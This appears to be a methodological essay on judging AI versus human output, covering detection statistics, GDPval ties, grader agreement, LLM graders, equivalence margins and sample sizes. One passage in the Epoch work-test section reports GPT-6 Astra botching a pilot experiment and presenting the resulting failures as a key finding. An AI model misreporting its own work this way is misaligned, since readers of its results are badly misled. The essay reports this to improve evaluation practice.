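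Automatic detectors in the same study varied as much as the people did. The commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles, and a version designed for disguised text caught 99.3%. Another, GPTZero, caught every article by GPT-4o but only 47% of the disguised o1-pro articles. A researcher who tried only GPTZero might have concluded that the disguise removed most of the evidence of AI writing.

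### Human and machine judges across six tasks

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) used many more judges (1,916 people and 10 AIs) in 72,191 tests. They judged answers from 636 people and 37 AI models in three language tasks and three vision tasks. The human judges saw one answer at a time, and half of the answers came from AI. The table gives their results from the preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, with d' calculated from the pooled rates.

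| Task | AI answers called AI | Human answers called AI | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 46% | 33% | 0.34 |
| Giving a one-word association | 47% | 42% | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 47% | 34% | 0.34 |
| Naming an image's main color | 61% | 45% | 0.40 |
| Naming three things in an image | 63% | 47% | 0.41 |
| Eye movements over an image | 50% | 37% | 0.33 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI is close to passing these tests. That is fair for these judges, although a d' of 0.34 would mean they could answer correctly on 60% of random pairs. Most of the AI models are now old, so the study is more informative about judges than about today's AI.

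The AI judges included simple classifiers trained on numerical representations of the answers' wording. On captions, a classifier reached a d' of 1.54 without seeing the images. On conversations, it reached 0.83 from only single sentences, while people read whole exchanges. Blenderbot, an early chatbot, was the hardest for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that even simple AI judges outperformed people, but this depends on how much training each received. Some people judged a small number of practice items with feedback. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on equally few examples, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word associations, and they were about equal on conversations. The fully trained classifiers show that AI and human output differ in detectable ways, but the retrained ones are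 a fairer test of whether people or classifiers learn faster from a few examples.

Classifiers also did worse on output from AI models that weren't in their training data. They were still better than human judges on captions and word associations, but slightly worse on conversations.

Thirty-three AI experts correctly identified more AI answers in the language tasks than other judges, but their accuracy on human answers didn't differ significantly. Their advantage was far smaller than that of Russell's experts. AI experts may not read much AI prose, and a caption or a single word is too short to show many of the habits that Russell's experts recognised.

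Judges can also do better when they ask the questions. Zhang and colleagues ran a live two-partner test in which judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, sometimes because it declined a question by saying it was an AI. Judges made some mistakes with a Llama 3 model without safeguards. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) compared people who read Turing test transcripts with the people who had held the conversations. The readers were less accurate and scored below chance overall, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when given the transcripts. Results from people who read finished conversations are therefore weak evidence of how well people judge when they can choose their own questions.

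### Seven chatbots and three detections

Language models can also ask the questions. Agarwal (October 2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported that seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The original paper, *When machines judge humanness*, describes 238 tests, in which models such as ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked a hidden partner up to ten questions.

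The two totals are compatible. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that 20 members of the research group served as human partners and that the seven models also served as AI partners, with either a minimal or a detailed prompt. If each of the seven judges met every person once and every model under both prompts, there were 140 tests with people and 98 with AI. All three detections came with the minimal prompt, where the reported rate of 6.1% is 3 out of 49 tests.

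The hit rate is therefore 3%. The value of d' also depends on how many of the 140 tests with people ended in a verdict of "AI", which is the number to look for in the paper. If it was four, d' is about zero; if it was 28, about −1.0; and if it was none, about 0.9 after the usual correction for extreme rates.

The chatbots' ratings suggest a negative value. Müller reports that the chatbots gave AI partners an average 88% probability of being human and real people 78%, a statistically significant difference. They most often justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or emotions seemed, and a language model's replies can easily show more of both than those of a researcher answering a chatbot's questions.

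This result is consistent with GPT-5's 90% on pairs of story answers, because the tasks differed. GPT-5 was told that exactly one answer in each pair came from AI, and the AI answers came from a model that hadn't been told to pass as human. The seven chatbots were older models judging one partner at a time, and their AI partners were trying to pass as human. Having the same chatbots compare an AI partner with a human one, or ranking the partners by each chatbot's relative probabilities as Laubrock did with texts, would show more clearly how well they can tell AI from human partners.

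### Matching the judges to the claim

| Claim | Suitable judges |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users can't tell | A broad sample of those users |
| Skilled readers can't tell | People who have proved their skill on other items |
| A review panel would miss it | Panels of the size and type that would do the work |
| Current detection software would miss it | That software, at the cut-off people use in practice |
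| The output carries no usable trace | Trained classifiers, language models and skilled people |

To support a claim about ordinary users, researchers need many judges more than many judgments from each judge. They should report the spread of ability as well as the average, so at least some judges must see enough items to get a stable individual score. They should also recruit from the population the claim is about, since students and paid online workers can give quite different results.

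Judges chosen for their skill need to qualify on a separate set of items from those used in the main test. If 200 people with no ability each judge 20 two-choice items, about four of them will get at least 15 right by luck. Those four would look like experts, but would average chance on new items. Skill also has to match the material. Untrained super-recognizers, who are unusually good at recognizing faces, performed at chance when judging single AI faces.

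Researchers shouldn't treat a panel's score as an individual's. The panel vote in Russell's study supports hiring five experienced readers for an important decision, but it doesn't mean that one such reader would be right 299 times out of 300. Researchers should report individual results beside the pooled one, and keep the judges from discussing the items if they want the judges' errors to be independent.

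To test the claim that no usable trace remains, researchers should train a classifier on plenty of output from the same AI system and then test it on new items. The claim becomes credible for that material if several types of classifier, language models and qualified people all fail to tell the AI items from the human ones. A classifier's success also needs checking, because it could sort a collection perfectly using an accident of formatting, such as curly quotation marks that only the AI texts have kept.

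## Comparing AI work with a human baseline

Claims that AI matches professionals are about quality, and identifying every AI report correctly doesn't show which reports are better. To test these claims, researchers have graders pick the better of two pieces of work or decide whether a single piece is good enough to use. The results of these two methods can differ a great deal from each other, and from the results of asking which piece is AI.

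### Why an even split doesn't mean indistinguishable

Suppose an accountant compares 100 pairs of reports, one in each pair written by an AI system and the other by a colleague. The AI reports all have longer summaries and tidier tables, so the accountant could identify every one. But the AI reports are better on only half the tasks, and the accountant prefers them 50 times. The preference rate is 50%, while the accountant's accuracy at telling the sources apart would be 100%.

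Let q be the average quality of the AI work minus that of the human work, in standard deviations. If quality varies equally in both, the chance that a grader prefers the AI item in a random pair is

AI preference rate = Φ(q/√2)

This is the formula for paired accuracy with q in place of d'. When q is zero, the result is 50%, however large d' is.

AI work can differ from human work in quality even when judges rarely detect it. Exam markers at Reading gave AI scripts higher grades than most students' scripts, though they flagged few of the AI scripts. In a paired comparison, judges are certain to identify the AI work 50% of the time and prefer it 50% of the time only if AI and human work come from the same distribution.

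An even split can also result from very different opinions. Graders may see no difference in quality, they may all agree that the AI did better on half the tasks and worse on the rest, or half of them may always prefer the AI's style while the other half never do. Researchers can separate these cases if several graders see each pair and each grader sees many pairs. On average, two graders will agree on nearly every pair in the second case but on only about half in the other two. Unlike in the first case, each grader's choices in the third will be one-sided.

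### Pass marks

When graders assess one item at a time against a standard, the pass rate depends on where they set the pass mark, just as a hit rate depends on the cut-off. Suppose AI and human work have the same normal distribution of quality. If graders pass AI work only when it is above average, half of it passes. If they set the pass mark half a standard deviation lower for human work, Φ(0.5), or 69%, of it passes. People would then appear to lead by 19 points, although the work is equally good.

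An AI pass rate should also be compared with a human pass rate. In the one-partner Turing test, for example, judges identified only 67% of real people as human. Graders should mark AI and human work in a mixed order, without knowing the source.

Pairing AI work with human work doesn't remove this bias if graders recognise the AI work, because a prejudice against AI lowers the score of only one item in the pair. If graders mark down recognised AI work by half a standard deviation, equally good AI work wins Φ(−0.5/√2), or 36%, of comparisons. If they recognise it half the time, it wins about 43%.

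### How to count ties

Suppose an AI system wins 40 of 100 comparisons with professionals, ties 20 and loses 40.

| How ties count | AI's score | Professionals' score |
|---|---|---|
| As losses | 40% | 40% |
| As wins | 60% | 60% |
| As half a win each | 50% | 50% |
| Left out | 50% | 50% |

When ties count as wins, parity is at 50% plus half the share of ties. If AI wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20%, a headline could report that it "matched or beat professionals 60% of the time", even though the professionals matched or beat the AI just as often.

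Careless grading also inflates that measure. A grader who skims both reports and calls every pair a tie gives the AI a score of 100%. Researchers can avoid this by publishing wins, ties and losses separately.

### GDPval

The best-known paired comparison of AI with professionals is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, usually taking over an hour per comparison.

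Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables better than or as good as the human ones 47.6% of the time, the best result of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Patwardhan and colleagues describe models as approaching parity with experts. But the 47.6% includes ties, so the human deliverable won outright 52.4% of the time. With no ties, parity would be at 50% and the model would be about 2 points short. If ties made up 10% of comparisons, parity would be at 55% and the model would be about 7 points short. Patwardhan and colleagues also state that models matched or outperformed the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit 47.6% unless they counted tasks in some other way. In a separate analysis of costs, they define a win as a deliverable that graders rate better, and don't mention ties.

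Pairs of human graders agreed 71% of the time, so the near-even result doesn't mean that they saw no difference in quality. Leaving ties aside, graders choosing at random would agree half the time, and 71% agreement is what we would expect if each grader had an 82% chance of choosing the deliverable that most experts would favor. Models came close to parity in some sectors and lost heavily in others, and they did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, so the overall percentage would change with the mix of tasks.

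Graders may often have known which deliverable came from AI. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but did not change style or content. They note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares until the researchers changed its prompt. The squares are a fault that should lower the grade, but they also reveal the source, and a grader who notices them may look harder for other faults.

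Rewriting every deliverable in one neutral style would hide stylistic clues to which one is the AI's, but it would also remove part of what the graders are meant to assess. Researchers could instead rewrite only a random subset and see whether the AI's win rate changes. They could also ask graders at the end which deliverable they thought was the AI's, and calculate a d' for identification from the answers. But if graders who correctly identified the AI's work also liked it less, prejudice against AI may have lowered their opinion, or they may have guessed that the worse deliverable was the AI's.

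### Losing to a professional and being unfit for use

A deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were catastrophic). In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar".

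GPT-5's win rate in the paper was 39%. If it lost the other 61% of comparisons and 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use, those unfit deliverables made up about 18% of its output. Some winning deliverables may also have been unusable, since a deliverable can beat weak human work without being good. Even so, a client who needed only acceptable work could have used far more than 39% of what GPT-5 produced.

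The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each AI deliverable with one from a paid professional, and the AI succeeds if a paying client would accept its work as at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a best result of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Claude Opus 4.1, a much older model, scored 47.6% on GDPval, which also counts work as good as the professional's as a success. The gap therefore comes from the projects, the graders or the standard they applied, so a claim that AI "matches professionals" means little without a description of the work.

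### Epoch AI's work test

The research group Epoch AI has tested models against the standard it expects of its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met that standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round in October, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as 11 tasks for six models. A score was the share of items on a grading rubric that the work satisfied, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand over the task. The two leading models averaged 65%, and Hong and colleagues count such a score as a failed task because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

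Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per item, it does so about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about 93% per item. Real rubric items aren't independent or equally important, but the calculation shows why a model can have a high average score and still meet every item on few tasks.

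One mistake can also spoil work that is otherwise sound. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been badly misled, however much of the rubric the work satisfied.

The finding that no task met the standard depends partly on which tasks were included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks is reasonable if the aim is to track what remains difficult, but a test without them can't measure what share of Epoch's work AI can do.

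An employee standard is also different from a measured human baseline. Epoch requires finished work to meet 100% of the rubric, but employees' first drafts may fall short of that too. If those drafts typically met 85% of the rubric, a model at 82% would be close to the employees, even though neither would pass without revision. Blind grading of employees' first drafts on the same rubric would measure the gap.

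### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models as graders. OpenAI trained one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the 71% agreement between experts. Without ties, chance agreement would be 50%, so experts agreed with each other 21 points more often than chance, and the automated grader agreed with them 16 points more often than chance.

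The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether a grader favors one source. Suppose experts prefer the AI work in 50 of 100 pairs, and a model grader disagrees with them on 34. If 17 of those disagreements favor the AI and 17 favor the human, the AI's win rate stays at 50%. If 29 favor the AI and 5 favor the human, the win rate rises to 74%, even though agreement is 66% in both cases.

Models may favor their own work when they grade it. Hong found that models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better human work. When the same model produces and grades the work, researchers should at least compare the AI's win rate under that grader with its win rate under experts on some of the same pairs. Using a different company's model as the grader is a sensible precaution, but that model may also prefer text that resembles its own.

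Model graders can also favor whichever item comes first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or asking a person to judge. Declaring a tie can inflate the score when ties count as successes. Suppose order decides the answer in 30% of pairs and the rest split evenly. The result is 35% wins, 30% ties and 35% losses, which a developer could report as "as good as or better than professionals 65% of the time". A grader that always chose the first item would produce a score of 100%. It is better to report flips separately from real ties, or to count each order as half a comparison.

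Scoring one item at a time doesn't remove order effects. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models choosing a score from a rubric tend to pick options at particular positions in the list. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the scores. Shuffling the options a few times and averaging the results reduced the error for most models, although agreement with human graders improved mainly for those with a strong bias.

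Studies disagree about whether paired comparison or single-item scoring is more robust. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested weaker answers that had irrelevant features the grader likes. Preferences between pairs flipped in about 35% of cases, but absolute scores flipped in only 9%. Part of the gap may come from the scales, since a small advantage can decide a close comparison but leave a score on a coarse scale unchanged. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that length and tone sway both people and models more in paired comparisons. But it also cites work in which answers written to fool the grader succeeded more easily against single-item scoring, and other work in which paired judgments agreed better with people's.

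These results are compatible if pairs draw the grader's attention to superficial differences, while a single answer gives the grader nothing to compare it to. Superficial differences are an especially serious problem for a human baseline, because AI and human work often differ consistently in length and polish. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests telling the grader to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting the longer answer until it is only 20% longer than the shorter one. Cutting may work for chat replies but would remove the conclusions from a long report. It is safer to compare the AI's win rate in pairs of similar length with its overall win rate.

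In a large study, the number of judgments required may determine whether to score texts singly or compare them in pairs. Scoring 50 texts singly takes 50 judgments, while comparing them all with one another takes 1,225, or 2,450 if each pair is judged in both orders. Paired comparison is practical if each AI deliverable only needs to be compared with one human deliverable.

### Who the humans are

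Whether AI work reaches "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

Participants' working conditions matter as much as their qualifications. People who get a flat fee for work that no client will use may put in less effort than they do in their jobs. A professional without the usual software, colleagues or time is a weaker baseline than the same person at work. If participants are allowed to use AI tools, the study compares AI alone with people assisted by AI, which is useful but needs a different label.

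The professionals in GDPval had some advantages over the models. The professional who supplied each deliverable also wrote the request, and so knew exactly what it meant. GPT-5 did worse on requests shortened to an average of 42% of their original length, because it struggled to work out the context. The tasks also went through an average of five human reviews, with revisions in between. If those revisions covered the deliverables as well as the requests, the professionals had extra chances to improve their work.

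AI systems can have the opposite advantage if researchers keep only the best of several AI attempts. If an AI system and a professional produce work of the same range of quality, but the AI makes four attempts and a perfect selector keeps the best, the AI wins 80% of comparisons. This is because each of the five attempts is equally likely to be the best, and four of them are the AI's. Real selectors make mistakes, so 80% is an upper limit for equal competitors. Patwardhan and colleagues tried this kind of selection in a separate experiment, with GPT-5 choosing among four attempts.

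The number of human deliverables needs the same care. Each GDPval model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The standard error of a rate near 50% would be 1.1 percentage points if these comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points if all nine judgments on each task were the same. Adding AI attempts or graders can't show whether the single human deliverable for a task was unusually good or bad. Having two professionals complete each task would help, and comparing their deliverables would show how often one human "matches or beats" another under the same rules.

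### What to report

Developers' reports often omit such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and that all three omitted a few. The standard recommends reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also recommends reporting human performance statistics, the testing conditions, the resources people could use and any differences from the AI's test. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's, the report should justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and give another point of comparison.

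These requirements suit other kinds of work too. A quality comparison should also include wins, ties and losses, the exact question, how far graders agreed and whether they could recognise the AI work. For absolute grading, it should give the share of tasks that met the whole standard beside the average score, and apply the same standard to human work. If a model did the grading, readers need its name, the prompt, the orders it saw and its results on a sample that experts also graded. An adequate summary could be quite short:

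Twenty tax accountants with at least five years' experience each completed 5 of 100 tasks. They had up to four hours per task and could use their normal software and web search, but no AI tools. The AI system made one attempt at each task with the same files. Three other accountants compared the two deliverables for each task and weren't told which was the AI's. The AI won 40% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 40%. When asked afterwards, the graders identified the AI deliverable 81% of the time.

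## Analysing results that look like chance

A score that doesn't differ significantly from 50% doesn't show that judges are guessing. The Finnish Turing test, with 36 judges, was too small to rule out even a moderate ability to tell the AI from the human.

A p-value is the probability that judges who were only guessing would score at least as far from 50% as the observed score. A high p-value means that guessing could explain the result, but a modest ability might explain it just as well. For example, GPT-4's pass rate in the 2024 Turing test had an interval from 44% to 63%, which is consistent with either explanation.

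### A null result from mostly AI texts

For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of short news texts from 1,054 people. Readers rated each text on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). Average ratings didn't differ significantly between texts by people and texts by six language models (p = 0.38), and they conclude in the abstract that "humans cannot reliably tell".

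About 98% of the texts came from AI. If the judgments followed the same mix, only about 46 of the 2,318 were of human texts, and this small group limits the precision of the whole comparison. The standard error of the difference, measured in standard deviations of the ratings, is √(1/46 + 1/2,272), or 0.15. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference 2.8 times its standard error, a rule that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies to its own null results. Here that difference is 0.42. If treated as a d', it corresponds to judging 62% of pairs correctly, and the study would still have had a 20% chance of missing it. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the same number of judgments would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12.

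Loth and colleagues report a difference of only 0.04 standard deviations. This figure seems to come from a formula that assumes equal group sizes. With 46 judgments of human texts, their t-value of 0.87 implies a difference of about 0.13, with a 90% interval extending to about 0.37. These estimates are rough because the published counts conflict. If 1,054 people had each judged at least five texts, as the paper states, there would be more than 5,000 judgments.

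Two other results in the paper are easy to misread. Average ratings for all six models were near the middle of the slider, which Loth and colleagues treat as chance level. But discrimination depends on how the same readers rated human texts, so a rating near the midpoint doesn't measure it. People who said they knew more about fake news were also more accurate (r = 0.35), but this may not mean they could tell the texts apart, because with so few human texts "accuracy" mostly measures how readily someone answers "machine".

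### Setting a margin first

An equivalence test can support a claim that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They then collect data and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the result supports equivalence. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to justify the margin on practical grounds before they see the data.

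The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error, and each leaves out 5% at one end of the interval's range. With a margin of 5 points on pairs, one test checks whether accuracy is below 55% and the other whether it is above 45%.

Some possible results with that margin are:

| 90% interval for paired accuracy | Conclusion |
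|---|---|
| 48% to 52% | No detectable difference, and equivalent within the margin |
| 51% to 54% | Detectable difference, but equivalent within the margin |
| 52% to 56% | Detectable difference, and equivalence not shown |
| 44% to 58% | Inconclusive |
| 57% to 63% | Difference larger than the margin |

A difference can be real and still too small to matter, as in the second row. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the 90% interval for the difference between listeners' ratings of two AI systems was 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale. The interval excludes zero but lies inside the margin of 0.25.

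The margin needs to be justified, because a wide one makes almost any two samples count as equivalent. Bi and Kuesten (2024), in *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods*, demonstrate the calculation with a d' of 2.49 and a limit of 3. The two samples count as similar in that test, even though judges would get 96% of pairs right at that d'. Even a margin of 5 percentage points above chance can be too wide if many people will judge the same item. A judge who gets 55% of pairs right has a d' of 0.18, but averaging the ratings of 25 such judges would give the right answer for about 73% of pairs if their errors were independent.

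Researchers who didn't fix a margin in advance can still report the smallest margin their data would satisfy. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for tests with more than 11,000 paired trials, where even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such a figure an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without establishing that smaller ones don't matter.

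In the experiment with undisclosed AI teammates by Yan and colleagues, the 95% interval around the d' of 0.12 implies a 90% interval from about 0.01 to 0.23, so the study would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.18. The data still rule out a d' above about 0.23, which is equivalent to judging 56% to 57% of pairs correctly, and reporting that bound is more informative than reporting "not above chance".

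### How many judgments it takes

Suppose researchers want to show that paired accuracy is within 5 points of 50%, and want an 80% chance of succeeding if judges are only guessing. The required number of independent judgments is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance of failing on each side of the margin, or 20% in total. The variance of a right-or-wrong answer at 50% accuracy is 0.25. With 860 judgments, the interval extends 2.8 points on either side of the result, so the observed accuracy has to fall between about 47.8% and 52.2%.

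For single items, we can apply the same margin to d'. Paired accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d' of √2 × z(0.55), or 0.178. When half the items are AI and judges answer "AI" about half the time, the variance of d' is about 6.28/N for N judgments, so

N = 6.28 × (1.645 + 1.282)²/0.178² ≈ 1,700

That is twice as many judgments, but each pair contains two items, so judges read about the same number of items in both designs.

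| Margin on pairs | Margin in d' | Paired judgments | Single-item judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.36 | 210 | 420 |
| 5 points | 0.18 | 860 | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 0.11 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 0.07 | 5,400 | 10,700 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample size. A single-item test also needs a larger sample when judges are reluctant, because rates near 0 give less precise z-values. If judges have a criterion of 1, the required sample size rises from 1,700 to almost 2,500.

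These numbers also apply only if there is no difference at all. If judges really get 52% of pairs right, which is well inside a 5-point margin, 860 judgments will show equivalence only about 54% of the time. Getting back to an 80% chance takes about 1,700 pairs. Planning for a small difference is safer, because AI and human work rarely match exactly.

### Similarity tests in food science

Food companies have the same problem when they change an ingredient and want to know whether customers will notice. In a triangle test, an assessor tries three samples, two of which are the same product, and picks the odd one out. An assessor who guesses has a 33% chance of being right. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), the international standard for this test, has separate statistical tables for showing a difference and for showing similarity. It defines products as similar if they are close enough to use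 interchangeably, and notes that it is impossible to prove them identical.

The standard suggests 24 to 30 assessors to test for a difference and about 60 to test for similarity. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2026), a draft revision, gives 32 to 36 and about 72 for the duo-trio test, in which the assessor decides which of two samples differs from a labelled reference. The draft also allows companies to state the margin in terms of d'.

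Those sample sizes would be far too small for most claims about AI. If two products are identical, 60 triangle judgments have an 80% chance of ruling out a d' above roughly 1.4. But judges with a d' of 1.4 would get 84% of AI–human pairs right.

The triangle test is less precise than the paired comparison test because assessors don't know what kind of difference to look for and have to compare how far apart the three samples seem. In worked examples by Bi and Kuesten, where d' is about 1, the standard error of d' is 0.31 after 100 triangle tests and 0.19 after 100 paired tests. The triangle test is even less precise for smaller differences. It also requires uniform products, such as cups of soup from the same batch, whereas two human essays can differ so much that one of them is the odd one out. The paired comparison test is the better model for AI studies, and ISO (2005) recommends it for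 showing either difference or similarity.

In *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, Christensen (2023) illustrates a planning risk with a company that runs 100 duo-trio tests to show that people detect a difference less than a third of the time. The company has a 96% chance of showing this if there is no difference. If people detect the difference a fifth of the time, which is still within the company's margin, the chance falls to 38%.

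### When judgments are not independent

The 860 judgments have to be independent, which in practice would take 860 people judging one pair each. Most studies ask each person for many judgments, and these tend to be alike because some people are better judges than others. If each judge makes m judgments and any two by the same judge have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r

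With 20 judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the study needs about 2,500 judgments from 125 judges. A correlation of 0.1 implies that judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the correlation would be 0.01 and the multiplier about 1.2.

ISO lets researchers treat three triangle tests by each of 10 assessors as 30 independent results when testing for a difference, but not when testing for similarity. As Christensen explains, assessors can't vary in ability if nobody can taste a difference. But a similarity test starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists, and people may vary in how well they detect it.

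Some judges of AI output can be consistently wrong, so accuracy can average 50% while varying widely between judges. A test of whether average accuracy differs from 50% therefore has to account for repeated judgments by the same judge.

Judgments of the same item also tend to be alike, because some items are easy and others are misleading. The same formula applies, with m as the number of judgments per item. If a study uses only a few items, adding judges soon stops helping, because the main uncertainty is whether other items would give the same result.

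### Averages that conceal opposite results

Suppose a study has 100 AI–human pairs, and 50 people judge each pair. On half the pairs, 70% of the answers are right, because the AI text has a familiar fault. On the other half, only 30% are right, because the human text has odd wording that people take for AI. Overall accuracy is 50%, but someone who knew which pairs were misleading could reverse those answers and be right 70% of the time.

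An equivalence test doesn't detect that people respond to clear differences in every pair, because it only tests whether average accuracy is close to chance, which it is here. Treating all 5,000 judgments as independent gives a 90% interval of 48.8% to 51.2% for average accuracy. But judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.16, which multiplies the variance by 8.8 and makes the 5,000 judgments equivalent to only about 570 independent ones. The corrected interval is 46.5% to 53.5%, which is still within 5 points of 50%.

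Comparing results across pairs reveals the problem. If everyone guessed, the percentage correct would vary between pairs with a standard deviation of about 7 points, because each pair has only 50 judgments. In this example, the standard deviation is 21 points. Researchers need several judgments per pair to make this comparison.

Averages can hide differences between groups of judges in the same way, as with LLaMa's win rates among students and online workers. They can also hide differences between the criteria being judged. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used AI judges to compare exam questions written by two language models with questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the questions were equivalent on eight criteria in every analysis, but both judges found that they weren't equivalent on two criteria about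 difficulty.

Testing whether individual judges have skill requires enough judgements from each one. In the study by Yan and colleagues, each participant judged only two teammates. The researchers calculated a d' for each participant, found an average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.70, and concluded that people were uniformly poor at identifying AI teammates. But someone who met one AI and one human could only get both, one or neither right, so luck accounts for much of the variation. These data can't show whether a minority had real skill.

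### A small effect on 1,999 pairs

In each pair of documents in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, one writer had been warned about AI detection and the other had not. Judges picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54.13% of the time. This figure measures how often warned writers' documents seemed more human. It isn't a rate of AI detection, because human participants with access to the same chatbot submitted both documents in every pair, and most had pasted in its text almost unchanged.

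If all 1,999 judgments were independent, the p-value would be 0.0002 and the 90% interval would be 52.3% to 56.0%. The effect would be detectable, with a d' of about 0.15, but the study wouldn't show that the effect is smaller than 5 points.

However, the judgments involve only 41 documents by 21 writers, and the rate at which judges chose a document as human ranged from 29.8% to 76.5%. The paper acknowledges that its p-value may therefore be too low. A rough check is to count documents instead of judgments. Judges chose 15 of the 23 warned documents more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 18 others. An exact test of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is still somewhat too low because most writers contributed two documents.

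One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two documents 72% and 76% of the time. Without those documents, the overall figure falls from 54.13% to 52.11%, and the p-value is about 0.07 even if the remaining judgments are independent. One person therefore accounts for about half of an effect that the paper describes as spread across the documents. Excluding that writer may be wrong, because the warning may have been why they didn't use the chatbot. With only 12 warned writers, we can't tell whether it was.

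### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the average result together with the variation between judges and between items. For a single-item test, it can take this form:

z(chance that judge j calls item i AI) = −c(j) + d'(j) × x + u(i)

Here x is ½ for an AI item and −½ for a human item. Each judge j has their own criterion c(j) and sensitivity d'(j), and u(i) is how much more AI-like item i seems than others from the same source. The model estimates the average d' and the spread of c, d' and u. For pairs, z(chance of a correct answer) equals d'/√2 plus one term for the judge and one for the pair.

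*Can Humans Detect AI?* plans a model with terms for judges and documents. The model would also need a term for writers, because without one it would treat two documents by the same writer as unrelated.

Mixed models can also separate differences in readers' criteria from the effect of the source. In the study by Loth and colleagues, some readers rated nearly everything as untrustworthy and others trusted nearly everything. If readers also differed this much in how they used the human–machine slider, the overall standard deviation would be larger and the standardised difference between human and AI texts smaller.

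The average d' from such a model is usually larger than one calculated from pooled answers, because the model excludes variation between items and between criteria from the standard deviation used to scale d'. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which d' their margin applies to.

### Hit rates of 0 or 1

The standard correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A judge with 10 hits out of 10 and 2 false alarms out of 10 then has rates of 10.5/11 and 2.5/11, which give a d' of 2.44. Another common correction changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items used to calculate the rate. It gives a d' of 2.49 here.

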